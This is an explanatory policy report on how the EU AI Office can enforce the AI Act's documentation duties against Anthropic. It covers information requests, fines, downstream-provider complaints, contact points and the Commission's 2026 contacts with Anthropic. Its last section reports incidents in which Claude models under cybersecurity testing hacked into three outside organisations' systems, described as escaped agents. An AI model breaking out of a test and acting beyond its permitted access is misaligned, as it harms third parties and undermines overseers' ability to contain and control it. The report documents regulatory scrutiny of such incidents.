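Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to compel providers to hand over their documentation. The European Commission's *Article 91* page contains the rules for requests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. A case could run as follows:

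1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but it can skip this step.
2. The Commission sends a request for the documentation, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. The provider replies. Its lawyers may do this on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.
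4. If the reply is not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
5. The Commission can open formal proceedings that may end in a fine. Before fining a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response.

Article 91 sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request. Anthropic should be able to meet a short deadline for the contents of the Form, because it must have had that information on record when it launched the model.

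Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider risks a fine for ignoring a request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue another, after which the company faces a fine for not responding.

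The AI Office could quickly establish whether the documentation exists by requesting it, but checking its accuracy is harder. It could compare the documentation with Anthropic's system cards and public training summaries, which should agree with it on matters such as data sources. In an evaluation, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, which would let it check the parameter count in the Form. But it could not work out from the weights how much energy Anthropic used or how it obtained its data. For those items, it would have to rely on Anthropic's records or on evidence from suppliers and other outside sources.

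Another difficulty is establishing when Anthropic completed a Form. Anthropic could in theory complete one after receiving a request, and it might look the same as one completed at launch. The AI Office would need earlier versions or dated records to tell the difference. The Code requires Anthropic to keep earlier versions for 10 years, but the Commission has only five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If a breach continues, the five years start when it ends, and action by the Commission in the case interrupts the period.

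### What signing changes after the first year

The AI Office judges signatories against the Code, but signing does not exempt Anthropic from these requests.

The leniency that the Commission promised signatories has also ended. During the first year, the AI Office could deal with providers only informally. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and so has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also has clients with an interest in them.

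Among Claude models, the leniency matters most for those Anthropic released during that first year, such as Opus 4.5. The European Commission's promise covered gaps in these models' documentation at launch, but not gaps that remained after 2 August 2026.

### The downstream provider's route

A company that builds on Claude can run a simpler test by asking Anthropic for an item that the Form assigns to downstream providers, such as the model's size range or maximum input size. Anthropic normally has at most 14 days to respond. A start-up could try this even before it has a finished product.

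A missing or evasive answer would be direct evidence of a gap, but a good answer would prove less because the company would still not see the items reserved for regulators.

If the company is dissatisfied, it can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, covers all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including technical documentation and information for downstream providers. The complainant fills in and signs a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and sends enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It can write in any official EU language. The Commission says the channel is for providers of systems "built on" a general-purpose model, so a company still planning its product may find it harder to show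 that it qualifies.

The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that complaining carries a commercial risk. The Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for 10 years after closing the file, and the accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself. A small company that depends on Claude might prefer to resolve the problem privately or switch to another model. A low number of complaints would therefore not show that downstream providers are satisfied.

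Filing a complaint gives the complainant one procedural right. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a decision on a fine, it must first let the complainant give its views.

Researchers, journalists and members of the public have no channel equivalent to the one for downstream providers. They can write to the AI Office, but without a downstream provider's formal status. The office's general complaints tool excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC Land.

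Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymous reports. These people may be the best source on whether Anthropic completed its documentation on time, since some could have seen the records. No such report about Anthropic's documentation is publicly known.

### Contact points at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Downstream providers need somewhere to send their requests, and two of Anthropic's main competitors offer a contact point on their websites. Google's page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, is for the AI Office, national competent authorities and downstream providers. Visitors select their role on the page, which refers to both the Form and Measure 1.2. Google handles copyright complaints on a separate page.

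OpenAI uses one form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for both requests for model documentation and complaints about its compliance with the Code's Copyright chapter. Both companies' pages make it fairly clear where to send a request, but don't show how complete the documentation is or how quickly the companies answer.

Whether Anthropic has a similar page remains unconfirmed. The contact details that Measure 1.2 requires could appear in a help article, legal notice or trust page, possibly under a title that doesn't mention the Code, so failing to find them would not prove that Anthropic hadn't published them. A downstream provider could resolve the question by asking Anthropic.

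### The AI Office's first checks

On 17 July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, the AI Office and signatories held the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for discussing how to apply the Code. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the meeting covered the chapters on safety and copyright. On safety, participants discussed how companies can monitor the use of their models after release, and when a company might relax its safeguards because a competitor has released an unsafe model. On copyright, they discussed the duty to publish information about web crawlers. Uuk does not mention any discussion of the Transparency chapter.

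The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

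According to Euractiv, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

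These are the only known official checks that bear on the training summaries. The Commission did not release the list of companies, so it is unclear whether the checks included Anthropic's summaries. The Commission may have checked Anthropic because six earlier models have no known summary, or it may have considered the published summaries sufficient for now. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on a Ukrainian website, the Commission confirmed recent contacts with Anthropic and OpenAI about cybersecurity but did not say whether either was among the companies checked. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

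The requests may also have covered model documentation. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted the necessary documents by now, and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. These extra questions suggest that the AI Office asked all recipients about the general duties, but they do not show that it asked anyone for a completed Form.

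The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The number of staff who review model documentation is not known. The AI Office may well leave routine checks of the Form until later, because it has dozens of providers to supervise and several serious incidents to investigate.

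### The talks about access to Claude Mythos

Much of the Commission's contact with Anthropic in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos, a line of models with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic first released only to selected organisations. EU officials wanted access so that they could prepare Europe's cyber defences.

In May, a Commission spokesperson said that there had been four or five meetings with Anthropic, but that the talks were less advanced than those with OpenAI, which had offered access to its own cybersecurity model (ShareCompare, 2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission said it would secure access if necessary once its powers began in August.

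Anthropic attended a parliamentary hearing on 14 July. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members asked about security and Europe's dependence on American models. In June the US government had temporarily required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's representative, Donny Greenberg, said the company welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA.

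ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The American restrictions may explain part of the delay. The dispute was about using the model, and model documentation had no reported role.

### The inquiries into escaped agents

The Commission's most serious known inquiry into Anthropic arose from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models hacked into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed the hacks in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Both companies informed the Commission before they went public, according to officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

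Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. The reported questions were about how the companies contain and test their models, which the Code's safety chapter covers, rather than about Anthropic's model documentation.

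It is also unclear when Anthropic received its request. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says both companies received their requests in October, but the topics Virkkunen listed that month closely match those of the August requests to developers of the most advanced models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Model documentation under the Transparency chapter has not been reported as part of the case.
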